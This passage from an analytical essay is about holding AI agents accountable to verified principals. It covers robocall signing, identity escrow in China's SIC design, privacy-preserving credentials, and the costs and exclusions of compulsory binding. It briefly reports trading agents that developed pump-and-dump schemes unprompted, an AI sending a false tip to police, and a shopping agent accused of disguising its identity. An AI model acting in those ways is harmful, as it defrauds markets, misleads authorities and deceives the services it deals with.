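Each of these accounts compares a single country before and after a change in the law, so they can't show how much crime there would have been without registration. But the monkey example shows that a registration rule may do little to raise p if nobody checks the applications.

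### Signed phone calls

The United States has tried something closer to Chan and colleagues' example of the scam-calling agent. In 2019 Congress passed a law against illegal robocalls, which are automated calls that usually play a recorded message. The law required phone companies to adopt STIR/SHAKEN, a system of digital signatures for caller identity. By May 2026 they had been deploying it for roughly five years, according to *Statement of Commissioner Olivia Trusty* (Trusty, 2026).

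The phone company where a call starts signs the caller's number and adds a grade. An A means the company knows the customer and knows that the customer has the right to use the number. A B means it knows the customer but can't vouch for the number, and a C means it can vouch for neither. The company that delivers the call checks the signature. The signature identifies the phone company that signed, which then has to say who the customer was, as with a software company that signs its agents' web requests.

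Robocalls remain common. YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Just Under 3.8 Billion Robocalls in October 2025* (2025) reported that October's total was nearly 24% lower than a year earlier, but the total for the first ten months of 2025 was slightly higher than in the same months of 2024. These totals include legal calls, such as appointment reminders. Scam calls were 86% higher in November than a year earlier, according to TransNexus' *Robocall trends in November 2025* (2025). Both companies sell protection against robocalls, and neither set of figures shows what would have happened without signatures.

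The effect is limited partly because many calls still arrive without a signature. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) put the share of signed calls at 54.8%, the highest the company had recorded. The system only works on internet-based phone networks, so a call can lose its signature when it passes through older equipment. In *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from November 2025* (2025), TransNexus suspected that some phone companies choose such routes deliberately.

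The grades help somewhat in identifying robocalls, which made up 1.6% of A-grade calls and 7.8% of C-grade calls in August 2026. But the ten companies with the highest share of robocalls among their signed calls gave 71% of their calls an A. TNS, another company that sells call protection, reported in 2026 that an A had become a less reliable sign of a legitimate call.

A more serious problem is that tracing often leads to no sanction. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a proposal from the US telecoms regulator, cites an analysis in which 25 phone companies accounted for 80% of the illegal calls examined. The regulator's robocall database lists almost 11,000 companies. In one case, investigators repeatedly traced scam calls to SK Teleco and told the companies that carried its traffic, but those companies kept carrying it. In the formula, p was high but s was close to zero.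 Phone companies earn money from the calls they carry, so they have little reason to turn a bad customer away.

A company that loses its access can come back under a new name. The FCC wants to require phone companies to ask any company that sends them calls for its real address, its business names over the past three years, and the names of everyone who owns at least 10% of it. Phone companies would also have to ask whether its owners or managers had faced investigations in the past five years, including at other companies. The FCC expects this to make it harder to appear legitimate, and therefore harder to return after a ban.

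A marketplace for agents could run a cleaner test than any of these. It could choose half of its product categories at random, require agents in those categories to have a verified principal, and compare the number of fraudulent orders in the two halves. Some fraudsters would probably move to the other half, as Korean users moved to foreign websites, which would make binding look more effective than it was. The marketplace would therefore have to check whether fraud had fallen overall.

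### Whom binding can deter

The effect of binding depends heavily on who is behind the agent. The figures below are invented, but they show how one weak factor can cancel the effect of the others. The gain from misuse is 200 euros in each case.

| Who is behind the agent | Chance of tracing them | Chance of a sanction once traced | Penalty a court can collect | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
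| A solvent local business | 50% | 20% | 5,000 euros | 500 euros |
| A business in a country that won't cooperate | 50% | 1% | 5,000 euros | 25 euros |
| Somebody with almost no money | 50% | 20% | 500 euros | 50 euros |
| A thief using a stolen identity | 2% | 20% | 5,000 euros | 20 euros |

Only the local business has a financial reason to behave. For the thief, the 2% is the chance that investigators look beyond the victim named on the credential and identify the thief. A prison sentence could deter somebody with no money, but only if the police pursue the case, which is unlikely for a 200-euro order.

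Bans can reach some people whom courts can't. A flower wholesaler can refuse to sell to a foreign business as easily as to a local one, and a foreign business that depends on those flowers will want to avoid a ban. But a thief with stolen identities can ignore bans until the identities run out.

Binding probably has its largest effect on people who intend no harm but could be more careful. Suppose reading the agent's receipts takes 20 euros' worth of the florist's time and lowers the chance of an accident by ten percentage points. If an accident would cost the florist 5,000 euros in court and the chance of tracing the agent to the florist is 50%, reading the receipts saves 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 5,000 = 50 euros in expected liability, so it is worth doing. If the chance of tracing were only 5%, it would save 5 euros, and a florist who thought only about money wouldn't bother.

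This reasoning fails if the principal had no practical way to prevent the harm, as with the false message about wholesaler C. Arbel and colleagues cite research in which AI agents trained to trade shares developed pump-and-dump schemes unprompted, driving up the price of a share and then selling it. The first owner of such an agent may have had no warning. Once the scheme is public, though, the next owner can test an agent for it before letting it trade, and has a financial reason to do so if others can trace the agent to its owner.

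## What binding reveals, and designs that hide the principal

A court can hold the florist accountable only if somebody can trace the agent to the florist, but the information that makes this possible can also end up with people who don't need it. A wholesaler that just wants to be paid may learn who the florist is, which of its competitors the florist buys from and how much the florist is willing to spend.

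### What an agent gives away

Flanagan imagines a traveller who asks an agent to find a flight that suits a medical condition, stays within a budget, and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. Someone who read the agent's instructions would learn all of this, while someone who tracked the traveller's browsing would see only visits to a few airline websites.

Some of this could end up in the agent's delegation credential. Suppose the traveller's agent asks a clinic near the destination about dialysis, and shows the clinic the same credential it shows an airline.

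The traveller's name is the most obvious thing to protect. The airline needs it for the ticket, but the clinic can answer a question without it. Even then, if the agent uses the same identifier for both enquiries, anyone who gets both sets of records can match them and learn which passenger asked about dialysis. Flanagan is particularly concerned about this kind of matching, since data brokers already collect data on what people do on the web and draw conclusions from it.

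The terms of the delegation may reveal even more. If the purpose field reads "interview in Hamburg on Tuesday", every company that checks the credential can see it. Spending limits are sensitive too, because a wholesaler that sees a limit of 500 euros in the florist's token might ask 490 euros for lilies that it would otherwise have sold for 310.

The simplest protection is to share only what each company needs. The airline has to know about any medical assistance the passenger needs, and the card company has to know the price, but neither has to know about the interview, which can stay in the agent's private instructions. South and colleagues also suggest separate credentials for separate parts of life, such as one for a work agent and another for a personal agent. If the two have different identifiers, an employer who knows the work agent won't recognise the personal one.

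A wholesaler can't enforce a limit that it can't see, so leaving the limit out makes the florist more likely to have to pay for an order that exceeds it. AP2 avoids this by having the payment companies, rather than the shop, check the budget.

None of these measures hides anything from the operator. A software company that runs the traveller's agent on its own servers can read the instructions, including the part about the interview.

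### Hiding parts of a credential

Selective disclosure lets an agent show some entries in a credential and hide the rest. The issuer attaches a random number to each entry, hashes the two together, and signs the list of hashes. To show only that the florist runs a registered business, the agent sends that entry and its random number. The wholesaler hashes them and checks that the result is in the signed list. Without the random numbers, the wholesaler could uncover a hidden spending limit by hashing every amount from 1 to 1,000 euros and looking for a match.

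The signature stays the same every time the agent presents the credential, so two wholesalers can compare signatures and discover that they share a customer. The visible entries can also identify somebody in combination, for example if only one florist in Delft registered in 2019.

*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* points out this weakness in the EU's digital identity wallet. EU law bars issuers, including governments, from obtaining data that would let them track users without permission. But the wallet's current credential formats use fixed signatures, so an issuer that sees one, perhaps because a verifier shared its records, can recognise whose credential it is. If the issuer gave the florist a batch of credentials for the agent to use once each, wholesalers could no longer match signatures with each other, but the issuer could still recognise every signature it had made.

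### A different pseudonym for each wholesaler

An agent can also use a separate identifier for each verifier, known as a pairwise pseudonym. One way to create it is to calculate

P = H(k, v)

where H is a hash function, k is a secret number that belongs to the florist, and v is the verifier's name. The florist always has the same pseudonym at wholesaler A, so A can offer credit to a regular customer or refuse one who hasn't paid. Wholesaler B sees an unrelated pseudonym. The agent needs a different signing key for each wholesaler as well, because a shared public key would link the two pseudonyms at once.

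However, wholesalers A and B both deliver to the florist's shop, so they can still match the address. They can also compare payment cards or order times. Pairwise pseudonyms therefore give much more protection to an agent that only compares prices than to one that places orders.

It also matters who knows k. If an identity provider calculates the pseudonyms, it can link all of them. If the florist calculates them alone, the florist can evade a ban by choosing a new k and returning as a new customer.

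### Proving that a verified principal exists

A zero-knowledge proof lets the florist's agent convince a wholesaler of a fact without revealing anything else. A small example shows how this is possible. All calculations in it use remainders after division by 23.

The florist has a secret number, x = 7, and publishes y = 2⁷ = 128, which leaves a remainder of 13. To prove that it knows x, the agent goes through these steps with the wholesaler:

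1. The agent picks a random number, r = 4, and sends t = 2⁴ = 16.
2. The wholesaler picks a random challenge, c = 3.
3. The agent replies with s = r + c × x = 4 + 3 × 7 = 25.
4. The wholesaler checks that 2ˢ and t × yᶜ leave the same remainder. Both leave 8, so the proof succeeds.

The check works because 2ʳ⁺ᶜˣ equals 2ʳ × (2ˣ)ᶜ. The wholesaler doesn't know r, so it can't work out x from the reply. An impostor who doesn't know x could pass only by guessing the challenge in advance. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long and take a remainder of s so that its size gives no hint about x.

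This proof would still identify the florist, because y belongs to one person and works like a name. An anonymous credential avoids this. The identity provider checks who the florist is, then signs the florist's secret. The agent later proves that it knows the provider's valid signature on some secret, without revealing the signature or the secret. Each proof looks new, so even the provider can't tell that it came from the florist's agent.

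The agent can also use the proof to show that an order is within the spending limit without revealing the limit, so the wholesaler can't use it to set a price of 490 euros. It can include a pairwise pseudonym too, and prove that the florist calculated it from the secret the provider signed. The florist then can't escape a ban by choosing a new k. This comes close to the one-per-person pseudonyms that Friedman and Resnick wanted for online communities.

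Even so, the proof hides only what is in the credential. The order for lilies still needs a delivery address, and the request still comes from an internet address. The proof also hides less when the group is small. If the provider has verified only twelve florists, a proof that the agent belongs to one of them doesn't hide very much.

### A name in escrow

A wholesaler that accepts an anonymous proof has nobody to sue if the florist doesn't pay. Identity escrow hides the florist's name from the wholesaler but lets an authorised body learn it under set conditions.

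The Chinese system in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* does this by dividing the information between two government agencies. The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, knows who the florist is but not which agents are the florist's. The State Information Center (SIC), which is attached to the national planning agency, knows which agents share a principal but not who the principal is.

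The system builds on an existing identity service for people. Under the Ministry of Public Security's *国家网络身份认证公共服务管理办法* (2025), a set of rules in force since July 2025, people can obtain a "network number", a string of letters and digits that corresponds to their identity without stating it. Suppose the florist registers as an individual and wants to bind agent 12:

1. The florist opens SIC's app, which passes the florist on to the ministry's app for an identity check.
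2. The ministry sends SIC a confirmation and a reference number, but no name. SIC always gets the same number for this florist, and any other organisation would get a different one.
3. SIC issues the florist a decentralised identifier, which the florist can use to link agents.
4. The florist installs SIC's connector, a piece of software, on the shop's computer. Agent 12 creates a pair of keys, and SIC signs a credential that links the public key to the florist's identifier.
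5. CNNIC, the registry for China's .cn domain names, gives the agent an address that looks like an email address.

When agent 12 orders lilies, it uses the credential to create a fresh proof that it has a verified principal. The wholesaler checks the proof and keeps a copy. The proof contains neither the reference number nor the florist's identifier.

| Who | What they hold | What they lack |
|---|---|---|
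| Ministry of Public Security | The reference number and the florist's name | Any record of the florist's agents |
| SIC | The reference number, the florist's identifier, and the agents' keys and addresses | The florist's name |
| CNNIC | Agent 12's address and public key | Any link to the florist |
| Wholesaler | Agent 12's address, orders and proofs | The reference number and the florist's name |

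If the florist doesn't pay, the wholesaler has to take its records to the police or a court. If that authority decides to pursue the case, it first orders SIC to hand over the reference number for agent 12, then orders the ministry to look up whose number it is. Only the authority sees both answers, so SIC doesn't learn the florist's name and the ministry doesn't learn which agent the inquiry was about.

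This protects the florist from companies and thieves. A wholesaler never gets the florist's name, so it can't leak or sell it. SIC's database lists only agents and the ministry's lists only names, so somebody who copied just one of them couldn't match agents to their principals. If one agency kept everything in a single database, one break-in or one dishonest employee could expose every principal.

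The paper assumes that the reference number doesn't reveal the person's identity, but doesn't explain how the ministry generates it. If the ministry simply hashed each person's ID number, SIC could hash every possible ID number and identify everyone.

### Where the protection ends

The same state controls both agencies. The law restricts when they may answer a request, but no technical barrier stops them from answering an improper one. If the law allowed it, the government could also match names to agents in bulk. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* acknowledges this as the design's main limitation.

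The separation may be even weaker in criminal cases. Law enforcement is among the authorities allowed to trace an agent, and the ministry that holds the names also runs the police. Detectives would have to get the reference number from SIC, but they would then request the name from their own ministry.

A trace can also reveal more than who placed one order. Agent 12 uses the same public address everywhere, and services that require proofs keep them. Once an authority knows that agent 12 belongs to the florist, it can attribute all of those records to the florist, including lawful purchases from years before. SIC can also list the florist's other agents, because it files them all under the same reference number. A separate number for each agent would prevent this, but it would make it harder to revoke all of one person's agents together.

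Companies don't need a trace to match records under the same agent address. In Flanagan's example, the airline and the clinic could still discover that they had dealt with the same agent, and the airline would know the passenger's name. An agent's actions can also reveal its principal, for instance if it books all of one household's appointments. The Chinese system therefore offers less privacy from the services an agent uses than pairwise pseudonyms do. The florist could compensate by linking a separate agent for each wholesaler, because the proofs don't reveal that two agents have the same principal.

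Nobody tells the florist about a trace made during legal proceedings. The paper presents this as normal practice in most countries and argues that only the legal authority could give notice. But the ministry looks up the florist's name, so the law could presumably require the ministry to notify the florist once secrecy was no longer needed.

Abuse would be hard to detect from outside. Each agency can log its own step, but nobody can currently combine the two logs to follow a whole trace, because anyone who did would hold both halves of the secret. The paper recommends an independent oversight body with the power to compare the logs, regular reviews of who may request traces, and published totals. It describes these as reforms, so the florist can't rely on them yet.

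The design also limits the wholesaler, which can find out who the florist is only through the authorities. The paper defends this limit by arguing that companies could exploit principals through any private method of identifying them. The wholesaler can't effectively ban the florist either, because it wouldn't recognise the florist's next agent. SIC can block all the florist's agents without knowing the florist's name, but only at the request of authorised government agencies. The paper doesn't specify which agencies qualify or how a blocked principal could appeal. A pairwise pseudonym for the florist at each wholesaler would have let wholesalers enforce their own bans.

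### Whether the system has launched

The paper announced a public launch for the third quarter of 2026. By early December, there seemed to be no public report of it in English or Chinese. The operators may have postponed the launch or started quietly. Yifan He, the paper's first author, told Ozelli in an undated interview from after April 2026 that his company was still setting up its agent identity infrastructure in China and Hong Kong (*Chinese blockchain and crypto trends to watch with Yifan He*).

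Several other Chinese projects did get under way. Organisers handed out more than 2,000 agent identity codes at a meeting on the national agent standards, according to Yicai's *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布* (2026). In September the research institute CAICT began a trial of its own agent identity network in Xiamen, after an earlier one in Beijing. Xinhua's *厦门智能体可信互联中心启动试运行* (2026) reported that six applications had joined.

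CNNIC, which would assign agent addresses in the SIC system, then introduced a different platform with Alibaba Cloud. It gives agents "digital passports" based on domain names, certificates and a public log. IT168's *阿里云联合中国互联网络信息中心推出国内首个智能体可信基础设施平台* (2026) called it the country's first trust platform for agents. This is weak evidence that the SIC system had not yet opened, because the article called the platform the first even though the Xiamen trial had already begun.

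In November the Cyberspace Administration of China and ten other bodies published rules for blockchain-based digital identities, *关于印发《分布式数字身份互通互认应用规定》的通知* (2026). The police verify individuals who choose to register, and the rules encourage using these identities for agents. The rules also let users sign their own credentials authorising somebody to handle business for them, which is roughly what the florist needs. The planning agency that SIC belongs to is not one of the eleven bodies, so it's unclear what part SIC's system will play.

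There also seems to be no independent assessment of the SIC system. The closest outside reporting is on RealDID, an earlier ID scheme for people that Ozelli lists among Red Date's projects. According to the South China Morning Post's *Blockchain-managed IDs arrive in China with new government-backed scheme*, RealDID was meant to ensure that only the government held identifying information, and its backers expected to issue 5 million IDs through 2024.

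Outsiders can't rebuild or inspect the system, so readers have to rely on the paper. Its first author runs Red Date, which helped develop the platform and owns shares in the joint venture that operates it. The paper promises to publish results after the launch, including unfavourable ones, but warns that some figures will be government data that it can give only as ranges or not at all. It also promises not to treat a small number of traces as proof of success, since that could mean that few people use the system.

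### Who should be able to reveal the name

The alternatives to the Chinese design differ mainly in who can reveal the principal.

| Design | Who can reveal the principal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| User-held credentials, as in the EU wallet | The principal | The principal may refuse |
| State escrow, as in China | An authority that can compel both agencies | The state may abuse its power |
| Threshold escrow | A minimum number of independent bodies acting together | Too few may respond, or enough may collude |

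With user-held credentials, the florist decides what to show each wholesaler. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* objects that the florist could show nothing, that nobody can approve thousands of disclosures a day, and that a court has no way to get the name if the florist refuses. The first two objections are weaker than they look, because a wholesaler can turn away an agent that won't identify its principal, and the florist could set a rule once, such as "give my name to any wholesaler that offers credit". The third matters most when the wholesaler didn't ask for a name and later needs one, or when the agent harms somebody who never dealt with it.

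Threshold escrow deals with the third objection without requiring trust in a single authority. It divides a decryption key among several bodies so that, for example, any two out of three can use it together. Suppose the key is the number 7. Whoever divides it picks a random slope, such as 4, calculates 7 + 4x for x = 1, 2 and 3, and gives each body one of the points (1, 11), (2, 15) and (3, 19). Any two bodies can draw the line through their points and find its value at x = 0, which is 7. One body alone can't, because a line through a single point could have any value at x = 0.

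The florist's agent would attach the florist's name to each order in encrypted form, with a zero-knowledge proof that it is the name on a valid credential. If the florist didn't pay, the wholesaler would send the encrypted name to the three bodies, perhaps a court, a data protection authority and a consumer organisation. Two of them could decrypt it together. If the agent used a fresh encryption and a fresh pseudonym for every order, decrypting the name on this one wouldn't expose the florist's whole purchasing history.

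Raising the threshold blocks more improper requests but also more legitimate ones. Suppose each body answers a legitimate request 90% of the time and wrongly approves an improper one 10% of the time, independently of the others. If two out of three have to agree, legitimate requests succeed 97.2% of the time and improper ones 2.8%. If all three have to agree, improper requests succeed 0.1% of the time, but legitimate ones succeed 72.9% of the time.

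These figures depend on the bodies being independent. If one government appoints all three and can tell them what to do, splitting the key gives little protection. The bodies also have to store, replace and recover their parts of the key for a whole country's agents. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* raises both problems but accepts that a threshold design would resist abuse better than its own. SIC's system doesn't use one because that would have meant rebuilding the national identity service, which already returns reference numbers to the organisations that use it.

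The idea of sharing the power to identify people is much older than AI agents. In 2001 Jan Camenisch and Anna Lysyanskaya proposed anonymous credentials with a manager who could reveal a user's identity when necessary, and suggested dividing the manager's role so that less trust was needed. In 2006 Stefan Köpsell and colleagues described a threshold system for anonymous communication in which several bodies would help to reveal a user's name, but only the police would learn it.

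### The case against a built-in way to trace people

Security researchers have long opposed "exceptional access", a built-in way for governments to get at protected information. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* recounts how Hal Abelson and colleagues argued against it in 1997, during a debate about giving the US government spare keys to encrypted messages, and again in 2015. They argued that it creates valuable targets for attackers, makes systems more complicated and therefore less secure, and encourages other governments to demand the same access.

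In reply to the first argument, the paper says that no single database in China's system contains both names and agents. This is a good answer to theft, but a weaker one to an attacker inside an authority that regularly traces agents, because that authority's case files would contain both. On complexity, the paper claims only a partial answer, which is that the system separates institutions and needs no new cryptography. It has no technical answer to the third argument. Once a government can trace agents, it can extend the reasons for doing so from serious crime to unpaid fines or political criticism.

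An escrowed name is less sensitive than a key to somebody's private messages, because the name alone doesn't reveal what they wrote. But agents' records can reveal a lot once somebody adds a name to them. A trace of the traveller's agent could connect the traveller to the dialysis enquiry and the interview.

*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* replies that if nobody could ever trace an agent, its principal would have immunity. But a wholesaler that has been paid in advance doesn't need the principal's name in escrow, so a system could require this only when an agent buys on credit or does something that could harm other people.

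According to the paper, escrow makes sense where people have more to fear from companies than from the state and courts can stop improper traces. Where courts can't, the paper advises against using escrow at all. It leaves open whether China meets these conditions. Chinese courts work under the leadership of the Communist Party, so it is hard to see how they would stop a trace that the party wanted.

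The paper predicts that countries with strong legal protections will refuse tracing requests from countries without them, and that the market for agents will split between the same two groups of countries. A wholesaler in Rotterdam could still sell lilies to an agent bound in China, but it would probably require payment in advance.

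## Who is shut out, and whether binding should be compulsory

Verifying a principal costs about the same no matter how much business the agent does. Suppose the florist spends 300 euros a year on identity checks, credentials and related paperwork. If agent 12 places 100 orders a year, that adds 3 euros to each order. A supermarket chain that spends the same 300 euros and places 100,000 orders pays 0.3 cents per order.

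### What small operators pay

Published prices come to less than 300 euros, but they cover only part of the work. To get a vLEI, the credential that connects named people to a company, the florist's shop first needs an ordinary LEI. GS1 (2026), the organisation behind product barcodes, charged between 40 and 59 euros before tax for a one-year renewal, depending on the country. LEI Registrar's *Legal Entity Identifier Cost & Registration Fees* lists a price of 75 dollars for one year, or 55 dollars a year for customers who sign up for five years.

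The vLEI costs extra. GLEIF's *Get a vLEI* lists nine issuers worldwide, eight of which have qualified since February 2025. Each sets its own fees, which GLEIF doesn't list. An earlier version of the rules (GLEIF, 2022) allowed issuers to change their fees every year without customers' agreement.

Checking a person is much cheaper. Stripe, a payments company, has charged $1.50 to compare an identity document with a selfie. For a small shop, the larger cost is probably time. If the florist spends a day each year gathering company papers, answering queries and renewing credentials, that day could cost more than all the fees combined.

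The software company that runs the florist's agent could spread the cost. If it pays 300 euros to verify itself and serves 1,000 shops, each shop's share is 30 cents. But with that credential, wholesalers could trace the agent only to the software company, unless the company also verified each shop. A florist who runs an open-source agent on the shop's own computer would have nobody to share the cost with.

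A hobbyist who builds agents and hasn't registered a business can't get an LEI. Open-source developers usually don't know who runs the code they publish, so it makes sense to bind an agent to whoever starts a copy. If a law made the developers responsible instead, they would have to answer for what strangers do and might stop publishing.

Google has announced a similar requirement for phone apps. In August 2025 it said that certified Android phones would install apps only from developers who had verified their identity with Google, even if the apps came from outside Google's store. The rule was to start in four countries in September 2026. F-Droid, a catalogue of open-source apps, warned that the rule would shut it down because it can't make volunteers register with Google. Google offered students and hobbyists a free account with a cap on installations, and later promised experienced users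 a way to install unverified apps. A similar exemption for agents might let a hobbyist run two or three agents with small budgets and no identity check.

### People without the right documents

About 800 million people have no official identification, according to World Bank data from 2025 presented at the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. More than 2.8 billion have no digital identity they can use online, the kind of identification that would be most useful to an agent's principal.

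Many of these people are too young to need a purchasing agent. An earlier edition of the World Bank's *ID4D Global Dataset* estimated that more than half of those without identification were children whose births nobody had registered. But it also counted 2.2 billion people over 15 in countries that offered no way to prove an official identity online.

When the World Bank asked adults in low-income countries why they had no identification, 46% mentioned the documents they would need to apply, 44% the distance to a registration office and 40% the cost. Women's World Banking's *Why women lack ID* (2026) describes how people need documents to get other documents. Women are more likely to face this problem, and in low-income countries they are eight percentage points less likely than men to have an ID.

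The World Bank found that at least 65 countries require a national ID to open a bank account, so most people who lack the ID also lack an account. Accepting a bank account as a substitute, on the grounds that banks have already identified their customers, would therefore still shut most of them out.

Other people have documents that the identity provider can't check. Suppose the florist moved to Rotterdam from Accra and applies with a Ghanaian passport. To validate it, a Dutch provider needs the public key that verifies Ghana's signature on the passport chip, and ideally access to Ghanaian records. If it has neither, it may reject the passport even though the passport is genuine and the florist runs a legitimate business. The florist could apply with a Dutch residence permit instead, but not every country gives foreigners an equivalent. The World Bank could confirm only 94 countries, just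 over half of the total, where non-nationals can register in the main national ID system.

### Customers who aren't worth the risk

An identity provider can also turn the florist away for purely commercial reasons. Suppose it earns 10 euros a year from each small shop, but 1 in 1,000 shops is a front for fraud, for which the provider would have to pay 20,000 euros. The expected penalty is 20 euros per shop, so the provider loses money on small shops as a group, even though 999 out of 1,000 are honest. Checking each shop more closely might cost more than the 10 euros the shop brings in.

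Banks have faced this calculation for years under anti-money-laundering rules, and some have responded by dropping whole categories of customers, a practice called de-risking. In 2018 the US Government Accountability Office estimated that about 80% of banks near the Mexican border had closed accounts over money-laundering risk. That figure includes any bank that closed even one such account, and some of those customers may well have been laundering money. But a 2023 US Treasury review concluded that profitability was the main factor in de-risking. The customers most affected included small money-transfer firms, which migrants use to send wages home, and charities working in dangerous places.

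A rule that made identity providers pay for every fraud by an agent they had vouched for would encourage them to turn away applicants who seemed risky. A duty to carry out specified checks would do less damage than open-ended liability, because a provider that had completed them would know it was not liable. The government could also require at least one provider to accept anybody with valid documents, as EU countries already do with basic bank accounts.

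### Whose signatures count

A florist who passes every check still needs wholesalers to recognise whoever signed the credential. Visa decides which agents its merchants can treat as approved. In AP2, each seller decides which agent providers it trusts to confirm that a user agreed. A wholesaler with little time will probably accept only the three or four names it has heard of, so a new identity provider will struggle to gain acceptance, however careful its checks are.

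Some gatekeepers also compete with the agents they judge. Amazon, which offers its own shopping agents, sued Perplexity in November 2025 and accused it of disguising the shopping agent in its Comet browser as an ordinary Chrome browser. A shop has legitimate reasons to want agents to identify themselves, but once they do, it can also block the ones that send customers to its rivals.

A well-known gatekeeper can still be careless. Chan and colleagues describe TRUSTe, a company that awarded seals meant to certify websites' good privacy practices but often didn't carry out the checks it advertised. A study they cite found that websites with the seal were significantly less trustworthy than those without it. One explanation is that untrustworthy websites had the most to gain from a seal, and it wasn't hard to get.

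Chan and colleagues suggest that companies that certify agents should be supervised and required to publish their methods. For identity providers, that could mean published criteria for accepting applicants, a deadline for decisions and an appeal to an outside body. A wholesaler could then accept any provider that met the standard, without assessing each one itself.

### People who need to stay unbound

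Some people could pass an identity check but have good reasons to avoid one. Chan and colleagues warn that less anonymity, or even the threat of it, could discourage whistleblowers, expose people to harassment and make them less willing to express new ideas. They conclude that binding may not suit every use of agents.

Suppose a hospital nurse asks an agent to sort through billing records and send evidence of fraud to a regulator. A design that hides the nurse's name but keeps it in escrow protects the nurse from the hospital. But if a government ministry runs the hospital, the nurse has to trust that nobody in the government will misuse the power to reveal the name, and many people would keep quiet instead.

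The US Securities and Exchange Commission accepts anonymous tips about financial fraud and pays rewards for some of them. An anonymous informant who wants a reward has to submit the tip through a lawyer who knows their identity, and the commission needs the name only before it pays. The same arrangement could work for the nurse's agent. The regulator would still have to deal with false tips, like the one Claude sent to the Philadelphia police, and agents can produce these in large numbers.

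Researchers sometimes have to hide who they are too. In the shell-company experiment, researchers invented 21 consultants who asked providers for anonymous companies. If every email from an agent had to carry proof of a verified principal, and each person could have only one pseudonym, the researchers would have needed 21 volunteers. If providers could see the principal's name, they would have noticed that they were writing to a university.

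Anonymous political speech has legal protection in the United States. Ohio fined Margaret McIntyre $100 for handing out leaflets against a school tax without putting her name on them, and in 1995 the Supreme Court struck down the law behind the fine. A requirement that every AI agent reveal its principal before posting an opinion would probably face a similar challenge, while one that applied only to purchases would be easier to defend.

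### An agent as a disguise for shoppers

In *Private Again*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) argue for unbound agents in ordinary shopping. Their example is a reader who wants a book on a stigmatised subject. Normally, the search is tied to the reader's account, the order to a name, the payment to a card and the parcel to a home address. An agent could use its own account, pay with a single-use card and have the book sent to a parcel locker. The shop would make the sale but could not connect it to the reader or to the reader's other purchases.

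This would also make it harder for the shop to discriminate. Mukherjee and Chang cite a 2012 newspaper investigation that found that the office-supplies chain Staples varied its online prices according to where it thought a customer was and how close a competitor's store was. They also cite a study in which lenders that used algorithms charged Black and Latino borrowers more than similar white borrowers. Such systems can discriminate by race without data on race, by using postcodes or spending habits that are correlated with it. If the shop gets none of this information, it has to treat all anonymous customers alike.

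The drawback is that any remaining discrimination would be much harder for victims to prove. US law gives them two main ways to prove it. A customer can show that a company treated her worse than a similar customer of another race, or that a seemingly neutral practice had a much worse effect on one group. Both require knowing who the customers were, but the company's records would list only agents.

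A lawsuit might not get that far. Since two Supreme Court decisions in 2007 and 2009, a plaintiff has had to set out specific facts that make her claim plausible before she can demand the company's documents. When agents are anonymous, she can't get those facts without the documents. Programmes that reserve contracts or loans for minority-owned businesses would also be harder to run, because their administrators have to know who is applying.

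Mukherjee and Chang also expect wealthy and technically skilled people to get privacy-protecting agents first, and shops to then direct their profiling at everyone else. They suggest treating these agents as a public service, which the state could provide or subsidise, much as public libraries offer free internet access.

The article is a legal argument and reports no tests of such agents. It concedes in a footnote that a delivery address, payment data or a device's technical details could reveal the information the agent was supposed to hide. The wholesaler would still learn the florist's postcode, because 40 bunches of lilies have to be delivered to the shop. That could be the worst outcome, because the wholesaler could keep charging more in poor districts while its records no longer showed who had paid.

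Discrimination may be easier to prove than Mukherjee and Chang suggest, though. A regulator could send the wholesaler a hundred pairs of agents, each pair placing identical orders for delivery to different districts, and compare the prices without needing any customer's records. The test would detect only discrimination based on something the regulator had thought to vary, and a court might still want to hear from an actual victim.

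A bound agent also protects its principal from a shop as well as an unbound one does, as long as the shop can't see who the principal is. Unbound agents matter most for people who can't pass an identity check, or who are afraid of whoever can uncover their name.

Shops may refuse anonymous agents, which US law seems to allow. Mukherjee and Chang compare this to the pass laws that forced free Black Americans to carry papers before the Civil War. The comparison is strained, since a customer whose agent is refused can usually still order without it. It has more force for people who can't easily do so, such as a blind customer who uses an agent because the shop's website doesn't work with a screen reader.

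### Letting unbound agents in

A wholesaler that wants to serve agents without a verified principal has to replace what the principal's name would have provided, and no single measure replaces all of it.

| Measure | What it replaces | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Refundable deposit | The threat of a penalty | Cover losses larger than the deposit |
| Payment in advance | A debtor to sue for the price | Compensate anyone except the seller |
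| Low limits | Knowledge of the customer's record | Stop one person from sending many agents |
| Human approval of risky acts | Confidence in the agent's judgement | Provide somebody to hold responsible |

A deposit works without tracing anyone. If a marketplace holds a deposit of D euros, and q is the chance that it detects misuse and keeps the money, somebody who cares only about money won't cheat as long as

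q × D > G

where G is the gain from cheating. With a gain of 200 euros and a 50% chance of detection, the deposit has to be more than 400 euros. Tying up 400 euros for a month costs an honest florist about 2 euros at an interest rate of 6%. But somebody who doesn't have 400 euros is shut out just as they would be by an identity check.

The deposit also has to cover all the orders open at once. If the agent can cheat five wholesalers on the same afternoon, it gains 1,000 euros, and a deposit of 400 is far too small. The wholesaler shouldn't decide whether to keep the money, because it would profit from every accusation. A neutral party could hear both sides and decide. The agent can sign its defence with the key it used to pay the deposit, so the principal doesn't have to come forward.

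If the agent pays in advance, the wholesaler doesn't risk an unpaid bill, but the florist risks paying for flowers that never arrive. A payment service can reduce that risk by holding the money until delivery. Paying without giving a name is harder. Under current EU rules, a prepaid card bought without identification can hold at most 150 euros and spend at most 50 euros at a time online, so it can't cover a 280-euro order of lilies. Payment in advance also doesn't help wholesaler C, who lost sales because agent 12 lied about its plants.

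A low credit limit per agent doesn't protect the wholesaler if creating agents costs nothing. If the limit is 20 euros, somebody could send 1,000 agents and take 20,000 euros' worth of flowers without paying. The wholesaler could set a joint limit for all unbound agents, for example 1,000 euros a day, but a competitor could use it up every morning and lock out the honest ones. Also asking each agent for a small deposit would make both attacks expensive.

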